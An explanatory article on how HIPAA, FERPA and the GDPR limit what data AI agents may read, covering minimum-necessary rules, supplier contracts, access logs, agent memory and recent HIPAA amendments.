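# Minimum-necessary data access for AI agents under HIPAA, FERPA and the GDPR

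## What do these rules limit, and what does an AI agent change?

HIPAA, FERPA and the GDPR are laws that restrict how organisations use records about people. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), a US law of 1996, covers health information. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), a US law of 1974, covers student records. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union adopted in 2016, covers personal data of nearly every kind. Under all three, someone who is allowed to see a record, such as a registrar or a claims clerk, may use it only for some purposes and often may use only part of it.

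Hospitals, schools and public bodies are connecting AI agents to these records. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools such as searches, databases and browsers. The laws still apply, because they bind organisations whatever means they use. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, takes this view in *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of its early thinking on agents. It says that an agent is not a legal entity and that the organisation deploying one stays responsible for what happens to personal data. The limits are difficult to apply to agents because legislators and regulators wrote them with human readers in mind, and an agent reads differently.

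### Whom the laws bind, and how a supplier comes under them

HIPAA binds health plans, healthcare providers that send standard transactions such as insurance claims electronically, and clearinghouses, which convert health data into standard formats. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) calls these "covered entities". The law protects identifiable health information held by a covered entity or its contractor, known as protected health information (PHI). Whether HIPAA covers a blood test result therefore depends on who holds it. A company generally has no HIPAA duties when a patient uses its chatbot on her own, but it takes them on when a hospital hires it to work with patients' records.

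At that point the company becomes a business associate, a contractor that handles PHI for a covered entity. HHS requires a written contract that describes what the contractor may do with the information. The contractor may use it for the work the hospital hired it to do and for its own management and administration, but not for other purposes of its own. In guidance on cloud storage, HHS treats a company as a business associate even if it stores only encrypted health information and doesn't have the key. That guidance is about storage, so applying it to AI is an inference, but a strong one, because a supplier whose model receives readable PHI with each request has far more contact with it than a company that can't decrypt it. Mere conduits such as the postal service are exempt, but an AI supplier that works on the content of the records would struggle to qualify.

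FERPA applies to schools, colleges and education agencies that receive money under programmes run by the US Secretary of Education. The regulation, as reproduced in the eCFR (the US government's online code of federal regulations), covers a whole university if any part of it takes such money. It protects education records, which are records directly related to a student and maintained by the school or a party acting for it. Its definition of "disclosure" includes permitting access, so a school that gives an outside supplier access to its student database has arguably disclosed the records before any agent reads one.

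Under FERPA, a school normally needs written consent to disclose a student's records, either from a parent or from the student once the student turns 18 or enters college. The exception relevant to suppliers covers school officials with a legitimate educational interest. A 2008 rule change extended it to contractors (Federal Register, 2008). According to the U.S. Department of Education's *Who is a "school official" under FERPA?*, the contractor must do work that the school would otherwise give to employees, and the school must keep direct control over how the contractor uses and maintains the records. The contractor may use the information only for the purpose for which the school disclosed it, and must meet the criteria for school officials in the school's annual notice to families.

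The GDPR applies across sectors to organisations that are based in the EU or that handle the personal data of people there, and it divides them by function. The EDPB, the board of Europe's data protection regulators, defines the controller as the party that decides the purpose and means of the processing, and the processor as the party that processes the data on the controller's behalf. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), by Spain's regulator, the AEPD, applies this division to agents. Under it, a company that provides an agent as a service is a processor if it handles the controller's personal data in doing so. A website that the agent consults for information such as opening hours has no role in data protection law, as long as it cannot link the query to a person. If a hospital runs the whole agent on its own machines, there is no outside party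 to classify.

Most agents fall between those cases, with one company supplying the model and others supplying the search, storage or scheduling tools. The controller has to work out each company's role. This is harder than with conventional software because one agent can pass part of a task to another. Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues point out in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) that the user typically knows only the first company in the chain.

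### Four questions, of which a login answers one

Whether a party may see the data at all, how much of it, for what purpose and for how long are separate questions. People treat them as one because computer systems tend to handle them all with a single check that either lets the user in or doesn't.

A teacher, as a school official, may log in to a school's student database with a password. EPIC's *Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)*, a guide from a US privacy advocacy group, counts looking up a student's standardised test scores out of worry about the student's performance as a likely legitimate interest. A teacher who just wants to find out the students' IQ scores probably has none. The login gives both teachers access. It also lets a teacher who needs one score download the whole class's, and it doesn't limit how long the download stays on the teacher's laptop.

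The three laws limit the amount of data in different terms. HIPAA's minimum necessary requirement calls for reasonable efforts to limit health information to what is needed for a purpose, though HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement* lists large exceptions, including disclosures to a provider for treatment. FERPA lets school officials access only the records in which they have a legitimate educational interest. The GDPR's data minimisation principle requires data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose.

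Limits on purpose are separate from limits on the amount of data. Under the purpose limitation rule in the EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), an organisation must collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not process that data further in ways incompatible with those purposes. The European Commission's *Principles of personal data processing under the GDPR* gives the example of a bank that holds a client's data for an account and a loan. The bank may use the data to check whether the client qualifies for a better loan, but it may not pass the same data to insurance firms without the client's explicit consent. The two uses involve the same data and differ only in the recipient and the reason.

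The GDPR is also the only one of the three with a general principle limiting how long personal data may be kept, called storage limitation. The European Commission gives the example of a recruitment office that plans to keep CVs for ten years, which seems out of proportion to finding someone a job in the short to medium term. The US laws limit retention through narrower provisions, such as supplier contracts or particular exceptions. For instance, researchers who receive student data under FERPA's studies exception must destroy the data once they are no longer needed for the study.

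### Where the ideas come from

Much of this goes back to *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, a 1973 report by a US government advisory committee worried about computerised files. It proposed a code of what people now call fair information principles. There should be no secret record systems. People should be able to see and correct what an organisation holds about them, and to stop it from using the information for a new purpose without their consent. The organisation should keep the data reliable and guard against misuse. FERPA followed a year later, in response to what its sponsor, Senator James Buckley, called growing evidence of the abuse of student records. In 1980 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted guidelines with explicit limits on collection and use. The GDPR's principles come from the same tradition. HHS traces HIPAA's requirement instead to the confidentiality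 codes and practices of healthcare.

Computer security has a similar idea, the principle of least privilege. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder argued that every program and user should work with the fewest privileges the job needs, to limit the damage from accidents and errors. The ICO treats managing an agent's access to personal information as equivalent to this principle. But least privilege overlaps only partly with the privacy rules, because it governs what a program can reach. A credential that gives access to a student's test scores works whether the teacher using it is worried or merely curious.

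The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, set out in 2004, does deal with the reason. It holds that an information flow is proper when it fits the norms of the setting in which people shared the information. The theory now describes a flow by its sender, its recipient, the subject of the information, the type of information and the transmission principle, which is the terms on which the information passes. Suppose a pupil tells a school counsellor, in confidence, that her parents are separating. The pupil is the sender and subject, the counsellor is the recipient, family circumstances are the type, and confidence is the transmission principle. If a maths teacher repeats this in a letter home, the subject and type are the same, but the sender and recipient have changed, and the flow breaks the norm under which the pupil shared the information.

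Kochar and colleagues regard the theory as a natural fit for agents and list three problems it has to help with. Someone must determine which data a plain-language request requires, data unrelated to the task must stay out of the model's working material, and an institution must grant narrow privileges before it knows exactly what the task will need. The last problem is milder with conventional software because a programmer fixes the queries in advance.

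### How an agent works, and where the data go

Suppose the maths teacher asks an agent to draft a letter to a pupil's parents about her falling marks. The agent's central part is a language model, which takes in and produces text. The model can't open the school's database by itself and, as the AEPD notes, has no memory of its own. Ordinary software around the model handles database access and memory.

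The teacher's request goes into the context window, which is the text and other input the model can use at one time. If a supplier hosts the model, everything in the window goes to the supplier's computers, so each record in it is copied outside the school.

The model next writes a tool call, perhaps a database query for the pupil's marks, and the software runs it. Many products make this connection through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to tools and data. An October 2026 audit by Kochar and colleagues found that 16 of 22 technology and AI companies used it in their own products. An agent does most of its reading through tool calls, and how much it reads depends a good deal on the tool's design. The AEPD gives the example of checking whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. An agent could download the list, and so process every guest's data,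 or ask the organiser about that one employee, and a human assistant could also do either.

Tool calls also send data out. If the agent puts the pupil's name into a web search or sends a paragraph about the pupil to a translation service, the search or translation provider receives personal data. The AEPD describes such calls as partial outputs that both the user and the controller may miss, because they never appear in the final answer.

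Retrieval searches a store of documents for passages related to the request and places them in the context window. It commonly selects passages by similarity, and a passage can be similar to a request without being necessary for it. A search for the pupil's name and maths marks could easily return the counsellor's note, which mentions the marks and the separation in the same sentence.

A model that has the marks, the note and an attendance record in one context window can produce a statement that appears in none of them, such as that the pupil is depressed. That statement is new personal data, and it is also health data. The ICO expects agents to infer personal information quickly and at scale, and warns that they may infer sensitive categories even when the task doesn't involve them. An access control on the health file would not prevent this, because the agent never opens that file.

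When the letter is finished, the session (one bounded conversation or task run) ends and the software clears the context window, but copies can remain elsewhere. Logs may hold the teacher's request, the retrieved passages and the draft. The AEPD observes that when one model serves several kinds of work, its logs accumulate personal information from all of them. The agent may also have a memory, which is information that the software stores outside the model and brings back into its context in a later session, so a note such as "parents separating, be tactful" could be kept for months.

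The agent does all of this reading under some credential. Ideally, this is a delegated credential, an access token that lets the agent act for a named user within a stated scope. The scope is the records, fields, actions and time span that the token permits. A narrow scope might let the agent read one pupil's maths marks for the next ten minutes and do nothing else. In cruder arrangements, the agent may run under an organisation's general technical account, or it may watch the user's screen and move the cursor. An agent that controls the screen this way can see and do whatever the user can, as the AEPD points out.

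### How an agent differs from an employee

The AEPD recommends starting any analysis by imagining an office assistant or outside agency doing the same job with the same data. This is sensible advice because the questions about purpose and minimisation are the same. The regulator adds that a well-designed agent might process less data than a person would. But an agent differs from an assistant in at least three ways that matter for these limits: how much it reads and how quickly, the permissions that come with the job, and what carries over from one task to the next.

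A clerk reads one record at a time, and reading takes effort, so most of the records that a clerk's login could open go unread, whatever the policy is. An agent can run another search in seconds. It may also choose which sources to consult during the task, so that a model, rather than a trained employee, judges how much data is enough. This doesn't prove that agents read more than they need, but the effort that helps keep people from doing so no longer limits the reading.

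Permissions are the less obvious difference. Institutions often give staff wider access than any single task requires and rely on rules to limit how staff use it, which the laws to some extent allow. HHS allows a hospital to let those involved in treatment see the entire medical record as needed, without reviewing each use. The U.S. Department of Education's *What must educational agencies or institutions do* allows a school to go without technical access controls if its administrative policy is effective. Such a policy works on staff because they are trained to follow it and could lose their jobs for breaking it. An agent that inherits a teacher's login gets the same access without the training or the risk of dismissal. The school can write the policy into the agent's instructions, but the ICO notes that an agent may misinterpret instructions, and the login could still let it open files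 the policy forbids.

Employees also remember information and sometimes gossip, but a counsellor who also coaches the football team mostly knows what not to bring up at practice. An agent's memory doesn't keep information from different roles separate unless someone builds it to. The AEPD asks whether an agent that handles complaints needs personal data about past customers in the memory it uses for new ones, and what the legal basis for processing that data would be. In a January 2026 report, the ICO says organisations should not give agents access to information just because it might be useful in the future. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, stresses that the report is expressly not formal guidance, but the ICO's position is still in tension with agent memory, which is meant to keep information that might be useful later.

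## What does HIPAA allow an agent to read in a patient's record?

HIPAA requires covered entities and business associates to make reasonable efforts to limit protected health information (PHI) to the "minimum necessary to accomplish the intended purpose" (45 CFR 164.502(b)). Each hospital or insurer works out its own limits under this standard, because HIPAA doesn't list the fields that an agent, or anyone else, may read. How much an agent may read therefore depends on its task. A hospital can probably justify giving a patient's entire chart to an agent that writes clinical summaries, but it would struggle to justify giving the same chart to an agent that books appointments.

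The standard applies to uses, disclosures and requests. Under the regulations, a use is any sharing, examination or analysis of PHI inside the organisation that holds it. A disclosure releases PHI outside the organisation or gives an outsider access to it. The requests covered are those that ask another covered entity or business associate for PHI. Since examination counts as use, a hospital uses a record as soon as its agent reads it, even if nothing from the record appears in the agent's answer. Within a minute, a billing agent could read a surgeon's note (a use), send it to a supplier's model (a disclosure) and ask another hospital for an earlier scan report (a request).

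### How a hospital sets its limits

For uses of PHI, section 164.514(d) requires the hospital to identify the people or classes of people in its workforce who need PHI to do their jobs. The hospital must then decide which categories of PHI each class needs and on what conditions, and make reasonable efforts to hold each class to those limits. A policy might let registration clerks see the names, addresses and insurance details of patients who are due that day.

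The procedure for disclosures and requests depends on whether they are routine. A hospital that sends the same kind of information to the same insurers every week can write a standard protocol that limits what it sends, and then nobody has to review each case. For non-routine disclosures and requests, the hospital must set criteria in advance and have someone check each one against them.

This division is awkward for agents. An employee who receives an odd request usually recognizes it and can take it to the privacy officer, but an agent that writes each request from scratch could send hundreds that match no protocol, and each would need its own review. The obvious solution is to let the agent send only requests that match a protocol and to hold the rest for a person. This solution is an inference, since the regulation does not discuss software here.

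A hospital may not use, disclose or request a patient's entire medical record unless it has specifically justified the whole record as the amount reasonably necessary. According to HHS, the hospital's policy on uses must state explicitly where staff need the entire record and include the justification. This matters for agents because the easiest way to build one is to put the whole chart into the context window and let the model find the relevant parts. Ease of building doesn't justify using the whole chart, but test results showing that the agent misses drug allergies when it sees only part of the chart might.

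HHS lets a hospital rely on a requester's judgment of how much information is necessary when the requester is a public official, another covered entity, a researcher with documents from a review board, or a professional who works for the hospital as staff or as a business associate. The officials and professionals must state that they are asking for the minimum. The hospital may rely on the requester only when that is reasonable in the circumstances, and it can always decide for itself.

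A hospital would be unwise to rely on an agent's statement that "this is the minimum necessary", because an agent that generates that sentence has not exercised a professional's judgment. The case is harder when an insurer's agent asks a hospital's agent for records. The insurer is a covered entity, so the hospital may rely on its request, and the insurer has its own duty to ask for no more than it needs. But if the insurer's agent asks broadly and the hospital's agent accepts any request from a covered entity, nobody has judged how much the insurer needs.

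### What the treatment exception leaves in force

The minimum necessary standard does not apply to:

- disclosures to a healthcare provider, or requests by one, for treatment;
- disclosures to the patient;
- uses and disclosures that the patient has authorised;
- uses and disclosures that HIPAA's own administrative rules require, such as the mandatory fields of an electronic insurance claim;
- disclosures to HHS for enforcement;
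- uses and disclosures that other laws require.

HIPAA's treatment exception to the minimum-necessary standard covers disclosures and requests, but not uses. The common shorthand "minimum necessary doesn't apply to treatment" is therefore too broad. The standard still governs what a hospital's own staff and software, including AI agents, read in the hospital's own records, even when the purpose is treatment.

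Suppose an emergency doctor asks another hospital for a patient's old records. The doctor's request and the other hospital's disclosure are both exempt from the minimum-necessary limit, so the doctor can ask for everything. When the records arrive, the doctor's hospital must still decide which of its staff may open them. The same goes for an agent working for the doctor. It can request the complete record, but the hospital must have a policy on what the agent may then read. That policy can be generous, but the hospital needs one even when the work is clinical.

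HIPAA defines treatment as care that healthcare providers give, coordinate or manage. The exception for providers' treatment requests therefore doesn't cover an insurer's agent that asks for records to manage a customer's care.

HIPAA's text doesn't settle whether the minimum-necessary standard applies when a hospital sends a chart to a supplier that hosts the model. The supplier is generally not a healthcare provider, so the exemption for disclosures to providers for treatment may not apply, even if a doctor will read the resulting summary. But the supplier could also be seen as only handling the information on the doctor's behalf. A cautious hospital would apply the standard to whatever it sends.

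### One patient, three agents

A man who comes into hospital with a heart attack may have a record that also includes a knee operation, diabetes and a depression diagnosis from ten years ago.

The case for reading the full chart is strongest for an agent that writes clinical summaries. Some antidepressants affect heart rhythm, so an old prescription could matter to a cardiologist, and nobody knows in advance which old entries will matter. The hospital could name the agent's task in its policy, justify access to the full chart and add conditions, such as requiring a request from a clinician treating the patient.

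Even this agent shouldn't get everything. HIPAA requires the patient's authorisation for most uses of psychotherapy notes, which are a therapist's own notes on counselling conversations, kept apart from the rest of the record. Separate federal rules also restrict records from substance use treatment programmes. In a policy, "the full chart" must therefore exclude both kinds of record, unless the hospital has checked that it may include them.

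A billing agent uses the record for payment, which has no general exception to the minimum-necessary rule. It needs the man's identity and insurance details, the dates of his stay, the diagnoses and procedures, and the notes that support them. It probably also needs the diabetes diagnosis, because other conditions that affect a hospital stay can change what the insurer pays. It probably doesn't need the records of his knee operation or old depression. If the insurer rejects the claim, an appeal may require earlier notes that the bill did not, and the hospital can treat the appeal as a separate task with wider access.

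The exemption for claims covers fields that the standard claim format requires, whether always or only in certain situations. It doesn't cover optional fields, so an agent that fills in every field it can may disclose more than HIPAA permits. A billing agent that reads more of the chart could also find more diagnoses to bill for, which gives the hospital a financial reason to allow wider access. But the hospital would have to show that this access is necessary to bill for this particular stay.

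The scheduling agent needs only a name, contact details, the clinic, the length of the appointment and perhaps whether the patient needs an interpreter or a wheelchair. The minimum-necessary standard covers what the agent reads inside the hospital whether booking a cardiology follow-up counts as treatment or administration, because both are uses. The name of an appointment can reveal a diagnosis, as "chemotherapy review" does. If the agent only has to find a free slot, the hospital's software could give it "40 minutes, clinic B" instead.

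Using one agent for all three jobs creates a problem. If it reads the whole chart to write the summary and then drafts the bill in the same session, the depression diagnosis is still in its context window. The hospital justified reading the chart for care but has not justified using the same material for payment, and the agent can use it without a new query that an access control could block.

### Is an agent a member of the workforce?

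The procedure for internal uses refers to "persons or classes of persons" in the workforce. HIPAA defines the workforce as employees, volunteers, trainees and other persons whose work the organisation directly controls. The regulations define a person as a human being or a legal body such as a company. An AI agent is neither, so on the ordinary reading it isn't a member of the workforce.

When the hospital's agent reads a chart, the hospital is using PHI, so section 164.502(b) applies. But the definition of "use" doesn't settle how the hospital should classify the agent in its list of roles.

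One approach is to treat the agent as the user's tool, like a search box, so an agent working for a nurse may read whatever the nurse may read. This approach is simple and the closest to the wording of the regulation. Its weakness, as with any inherited login, is that the agent can read every chart the nurse's role covers, which may include every patient on the ward, while the nurse opens only the charts she has reason to open.

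The other approach is to give each agent task its own entry in the policy, with its own categories and conditions, as if it were a new class of staff. No provision clearly requires this, but it better fits the duty to make *reasonable* efforts, because what is reasonable depends partly on what is practicable. A hospital can't easily change a nurse's access for each task in a shift, but it can configure software that way. An investigator could fairly ask why a hospital gave its scheduling agent a nurse's login when it could have limited the agent to six fields.

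### What the supplier's contract must restrict

Since 2013 the minimum necessary standard has applied directly to business associates, including AI suppliers that handle PHI for a hospital. A supplier that uses more PHI than the job needs can't defend itself by saying the hospital sent too much.

The supplier's contract generally can't permit anything that the hospital itself couldn't lawfully do. The supplier must also use appropriate safeguards, report any use that the contract doesn't allow, and bind its subcontractors to the same restrictions. When the contract ends, the supplier must return or destroy the PHI if feasible.

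Lawyers drafted these terms for companies such as billing firms and storage providers, and several are hard to apply to an agent. The subcontractor clause may have to cover a search service that the agent calls during a task, if the query contains PHI. The duty to report could apply when an agent opens a chart outside its permitted task, even if no human sees the result. The "return or destroy" requirement has to cover prompts, logs, cached documents and agent memory as well as databases, because all of these can contain pieces of charts.

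A supplier that trains a general model on a hospital's PHI to improve its product is no longer just doing the hospital's work, and a contract for writing summaries wouldn't authorise the training. The supplier also can't easily remove one patient's information from a trained model. If the supplier can't feasibly return or destroy the PHI, the contract must extend its protections to what remains and limit further use to the purposes that make return or destruction infeasible. That would be difficult for a model that serves thousands of other customers. A hospital does better to prohibit the training at the start, and to state in the contract how long the supplier may keep prompts and whether its staff may read them.

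The contract also has to match the hospital's policy. If the policy limits the scheduling agent to six fields but the contract lets the supplier receive "data needed to provide the services", the six-field limit binds only the hospital.

### Access controls, logs and what regulators have said about AI

HIPAA's Security Rule covers electronic PHI and deals with software more directly than the Privacy Rule, which contains the minimum necessary standard. Under section 164.312(a), systems must allow access only to "persons or software programs" to which the organisation has granted access rights. Section 164.308(a)(4) requires the policies for granting those rights to be consistent with the Privacy Rule. Together, these provisions give a fairly good legal basis for treating an agent as having its own access rights. A hospital that has decided what its billing agent needs should configure its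 systems to match.

The rule also requires a unique name or number for each user, a way to verify the identity of anyone seeking access, and audit controls that record and examine activity in systems containing electronic PHI. Organisations must regularly review these activity records. Regulators have punished hospitals whose staff looked at charts without a reason, and hospitals often find such staff through access logs.

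If an agent uses a nurse's login, the access log would show that the nurse opened 300 charts in an hour, and an investigator couldn't tell which ones she opened herself. Giving the agent its own identity, and recording which person it was working for, solves that problem. But many logs record only that someone opened a chart, not what they read. A useful log for an agent would list each tool call and the fields it returned. The Security Rule doesn't specify that level of detail, although software can produce it more easily for an agent than for a person looking at a screen.

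Other controls work less well for agents. Automatic logoff protects a terminal after a clerk walks away, but an agent running through a queue of tasks is never idle. A login also doesn't show the purpose of the access. Narrower credentials, such as the scopes in SMART on FHIR (a standard for connecting apps to health records), can express part of the policy.

In January 2025 HHS proposed a much stricter Security Rule. It would require an inventory of the technology that handles electronic PHI and make nearly all of the rule's specifications mandatory, whereas organisations can currently adopt alternatives to some of them. HHS has since moved its target date to July 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS updates HIPAA rulemaking timeframes* (2026). The law firm suspects that HHS will finalise only some of the proposals, probably the less controversial ones. Alston & Bird (2026), another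 law firm, also thinks a final rule in some form is likely, despite strong industry opposition.

Part of that opposition is about vagueness. The EHR Association, the trade group for makers of health record software, objects in *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) that the proposal would require encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any. The existing rule applies until HHS finalises a new one, so hospitals can't wait for a possible new version before controlling an agent's access.

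In the explanation accompanying the proposal, HHS, whose Office for Civil Rights (OCR) enforces HIPAA, also said that it expects organisations to include AI tools in their risk analyses. It expects them to consider the type and amount of electronic PHI that a tool accesses, and who receives the data and the output. This is helpful because it treats the amount an AI tool reads as a risk in itself. But HHS was discussing AI tools in general, and it didn't explain how to apply the minimum necessary standard to an agent that chooses its own searches.

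OCR's main guidance on the standard, whose text OCR last revised in April 2003, doesn't explain it either. Its examples are doctors, nurses and other people. HHS concedes there that guidance can't cover every application of the standard, and leaves room for each organisation's circumstances. *HIPAA Update* (Emmert, 2026), a lawyer's overview, lists AI and vendor oversight among the newer problems facing healthcare organisations. The advice above on separate roles for agents, appeals as separate tasks and agents that trade requests is inferred from rules about people, and a hospital should label it as inference in its own policy.

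### The amendments of November 2026

More recently, HHS amended the Privacy Rule itself. The amendments appeared in the Federal Register on November 19, 2026 (91 Fed. Reg. 74848), and take effect on January 19, 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, report B-338944 by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) reports that covered entities then have 180 days to comply, with a longer transition for updating some business associate contracts. The 180 days end on a Sunday, and an investment newsletter, *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records* (Gayed, 2026), gives the compliance date as Monday, July 19, 2027.

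The amendments began as a January 2021 proposal, which OCR described as part of a "Regulatory Sprint to Coordinated Care", according to the law firm Hall Render. According to GAO, HHS reasoned that parts of the Privacy Rule may discourage organisations from coordinating a patient's care and slow the move to value-based care, in which insurers pay providers for keeping people well instead of for each service.

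The 2021 proposal would have added an exception to the minimum necessary standard for disclosures to, and requests by, health plans and healthcare providers to coordinate an individual patient's care. The treatment exception already covers much of this work for providers, so the change would mainly have benefited insurers, whose care managers would no longer have had to limit these requests to the minimum necessary.

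HHS could have adopted the proposal's other care coordination measures without this exception, so the final rule may not contain it. Before widening its agent's requests, an insurer should check the amended list of exceptions in section 164.502(b)(2) and HHS's reasons for the decision in the explanation published with the rule. An exception in the proposed form would let a care management agent ask a hospital for a member's record without a minimum-necessary limit. The standard would still apply to the insurer's internal uses, because the proposal, like the treatment exception, covered only disclosures and requests. The proposal also would not have covered agents that scan a whole population of members to find those with high costs.

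The final rule adds a permission to share PHI outside healthcare. As Gayed describes it, section 164.506(c)(6) lets covered entities disclose PHI without the patient's authorisation to social services agencies, community organisations, providers of home-based care and similar bodies, but only to coordinate an individual's care. Gayed gives the example of a diabetic patient who keeps missing appointments because of a housing problem, so the insurer's care manager needs to talk to the housing agency.

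Even when HIPAA permits a disclosure, the minimum necessary standard limits how much information the housing agency gets, unless an exception applies. The agency may need to know that the patient must have a working refrigerator for his insulin, but it doesn't need his blood test results or psychiatric history. An AI agent with the full chart in its context window could easily put too much into the letter. The mistake would be hard to undo, because a housing agency is usually not a covered entity and HIPAA may not limit what it does with the letter afterwards.

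Pennic also reports that the final rule defines "electronic health record" broadly, including imaging, laboratory and billing data as well as what clinicians write. A contract that gives an agent "access to the electronic health record" therefore leaves the scope of that access largely unspecified.

Personal health apps are treated differently because they act for the patient. *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients' access through personal health apps* (Health Data Management, 2026) reports that, under the final rule, patients' right to their own records includes receiving them through such an app, if the organisation can produce them in that form. The article adds that the organisation can't charge for this, and that the general deadline for answering a patient's request falls from 30 days to 15. At the conference it covers, Kristen Valdes, who runs a health data company, described using more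 than 40 patient portals for a daughter with a rare disease. An agent that collected the records from all of them would save a parent a lot of work.

The minimum necessary limit doesn't apply to what a patient's own agent collects for them, because disclosures to the patient are exempt. The rule separates apps that people use for themselves from products that act for a healthcare organisation, and Health Data Management points out that one company may offer both. The same model might read a woman's complete record when she connects it to her own health app, but only her name and appointment times when it works for her hospital's booking desk. A hospital can't avoid the minimum necessary limit by having its own agent collect the record through the patient's app, because the agent would still be working for the hospital.

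## What does FERPA allow an agent to read in a student's record?

FERPA has no minimum necessary clause. Instead, its school official exception limits access to records in which an official has a "legitimate educational interest". The school must use reasonable methods to ensure that officials see only those records (34 CFR 99.31(a)(1)), and those who receive the information generally may not pass it on or use it for another purpose (99.33). An agent's limits therefore depend mostly on who is using it and why, and FERPA lets the school define much of that.

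### What counts as a legitimate educational interest

The regulations, reproduced in the U.S. Department of Education's *FERPA*, don't define "legitimate educational interest" and leave each school to set the criteria in its annual notice. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, the term is commonly understood to start with an interest in the particular student. That description fits an adviser who opens the file of a student she is about to meet better than it fits her agent searching every file in the college for students who resemble him. The college might justify such a search as a way to find students at risk of dropping out, but it should put that purpose in its criteria rather than stretch one adviser's interest in one student to cover the search.

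The Department of Education states in its Federal Register explanation of the 2008 rules that a school violates FERPA if it discloses records to a school official without also determining that the official has a legitimate educational interest. During the consultation, one parent complained that her district's software gave all school officials unrestricted access to the plans of every special education student. An agent given such a login could search all the plans at once.

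FERPA requires schools to limit which records an official can access, but not how much of each record the official can read. The regulations define a record as any information recorded in any way, so a school could treat a single grade as a record and limit access field by field, but no provision clearly requires it to. FERPA is looser than HIPAA in this respect. An agent answering a question about one course can probably read the student's whole transcript, but it probably can't open the disciplinary file.

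FERPA also differs from HIPAA in what triggers it. Its consent rule governs disclosure to a "party", which the regulations define as an individual, agency, institution or organisation, rather than internal reading. Software is none of these, so if a college runs the model on its own computers, the agent's reading is arguably not a disclosure, and the disclosure happens when an adviser sees the output. This is an inference from the definitions, and a college would be unwise to rely on it to let its agent read everything, because the agent would then have to leave the right things out of its output every time. The argument doesn't apply if a supplier hosts the model, because the supplier is a party.

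A school may disclose "directory information", such as names, email addresses and fields of study, to recipients with no educational interest in it, if the school has told families which types of information it treats this way and has let them opt out. An agent can still reveal protected information by how it selects students. For example, a list of email addresses for students on academic probation shows who is on probation, even if it contains nothing else. The regulations forbid schools to disclose or confirm directory information without consent when non-directory information is used to help identify the student.

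### Can a supplier's advising agent qualify?

Suppose a college buys an advising agent from a software company. The agent reads transcripts, recommends courses and drafts messages for human advisers. The college can share student records with the company without each student's consent only if the company meets the conditions for an outside school official.

The company must perform a service for which the college would otherwise use employees. Colleges employ advisers, so an advising agent easily meets this condition, even though no employee could read 10,000 transcripts overnight. The Department explained in 2008 that a district may share records with outside lawyers even if it has never employed a lawyer. But the contractor must be "acting for" the school, not selling products. For example, the Department says an insurance company that wants to offer students a discount on car insurance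 can't use the exception. An advising agent that also promotes its maker's paid exam courses is both acting for the college and selling products, so the college should keep student records out of the promotion.

The company must also be under the college's direct control. The Department says this means the college can control how the company keeps, uses and passes on the records, for example by requiring it to make them available to parents on request. It doesn't make the company's staff college employees. FERPA doesn't require a written contract, since that would be absurd for parents who volunteer in a classroom, but the Department recommends that contracts for web and email services prohibit any use the school hasn't authorised.

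An agent makes direct control harder to demonstrate because it chooses its own searches and the supplier can change the model behind it. A reasonable test is whether the college can decide which records the agent opens, find out which ones it opened, obtain copies and have them deleted. Standard terms that the supplier can change on its own would make that difficult. Pasting a pupil's file into a personal chatbot account almost certainly fails the test, however good the teacher's reason, because the school doesn't control the account.

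Finally, the company must obey the limits on use and redisclosure. It may use the transcripts for advising but not for its own purposes. In 2008, one commenter worried that a contractor serving several institutions would use all their records for unrelated activities. The Department replied that the limit on use already prohibited this.

A company that trains a general model on the transcripts to improve its products is hard to describe as just advising the college's students. It might instead rely on FERPA's exception for studies, which covers organisations that develop predictive tests or improve instruction for schools. A dropout model built for the college could perhaps qualify, but a general model sold to other customers fits badly. The exception requires a written agreement stating the study's purpose, scope and duration, and the data must be destroyed afterwards.

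An agent can redisclose student data to another party when it searches the web or calls another company's model. The regulations let a school permit redisclosure on its behalf if each disclosure fits an exception to consent and the school records the additional parties and their legitimate interests. If an agent picks a new outside tool in the middle of a task, the school has no chance to meet these conditions. The safest arrangement is a fixed list of tools, where the school approves each one that receives student data.

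FERPA's regulations generally require a college to record who received a student's information, but they exempt disclosures to school officials. In 2008 the Department of Education extended this exemption to contractors, on the ground that logging them would be "overly burdensome and unworkable". That reasoning was fair for parent volunteers and bus companies, but it is much weaker for an agent, whose tool calls software can record automatically. The exemption still applies, so a college that wants an access log has to ask for it in the contract.

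### When do an agent's notes become education records?

An advising agent may write that a student is "at high risk of dropping out" or "seems overwhelmed since his father's illness". Both statements are about a particular student, so they are education records if the college, or a party acting for it, maintains them.

The Supreme Court considered the word "maintain" in *Owasso Independent School District v. Falvo* (2002), a case about pupils who marked one another's papers. It held that FERPA didn't cover the marks at least until the teacher had collected and recorded them. By that reasoning, text that exists only in the agent's context window and disappears with the session is probably not an education record, but a risk label that the agent saves to the student's profile is one.

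It is harder to say whether logs and agent memory count as education records. A supplier's log that keeps the same sentence for 30 days preserves it on the college's behalf. The argument against counting the log is that the Court in *Owasso* had in mind something like a filing cabinet in a records room or a permanent secure database. A federal court in California reasoned similarly in 2009, when it held that emails were not education records unless the education office had put them in the student's file. A short-lived technical log might not count for the same reason. The argument is weaker for agent memory, because the software keeps it so that someone can use it again when dealing with that student.

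Calling the agent's memory "temporary notes" would do little to exempt it from FERPA. In a January 2026 finding against California's education department, the U.S. Department of Education (2026) argued that FERPA has no exception for "unofficial" records and that a school's label doesn't decide whether it maintains a document. The case concerned plans for supporting students' gender identity that some schools kept separate from the files parents could see. The State of California (2026) sued the Department over the finding in February. The Department's argument about labels would apply equally to a supplier's hidden field of risk scores.

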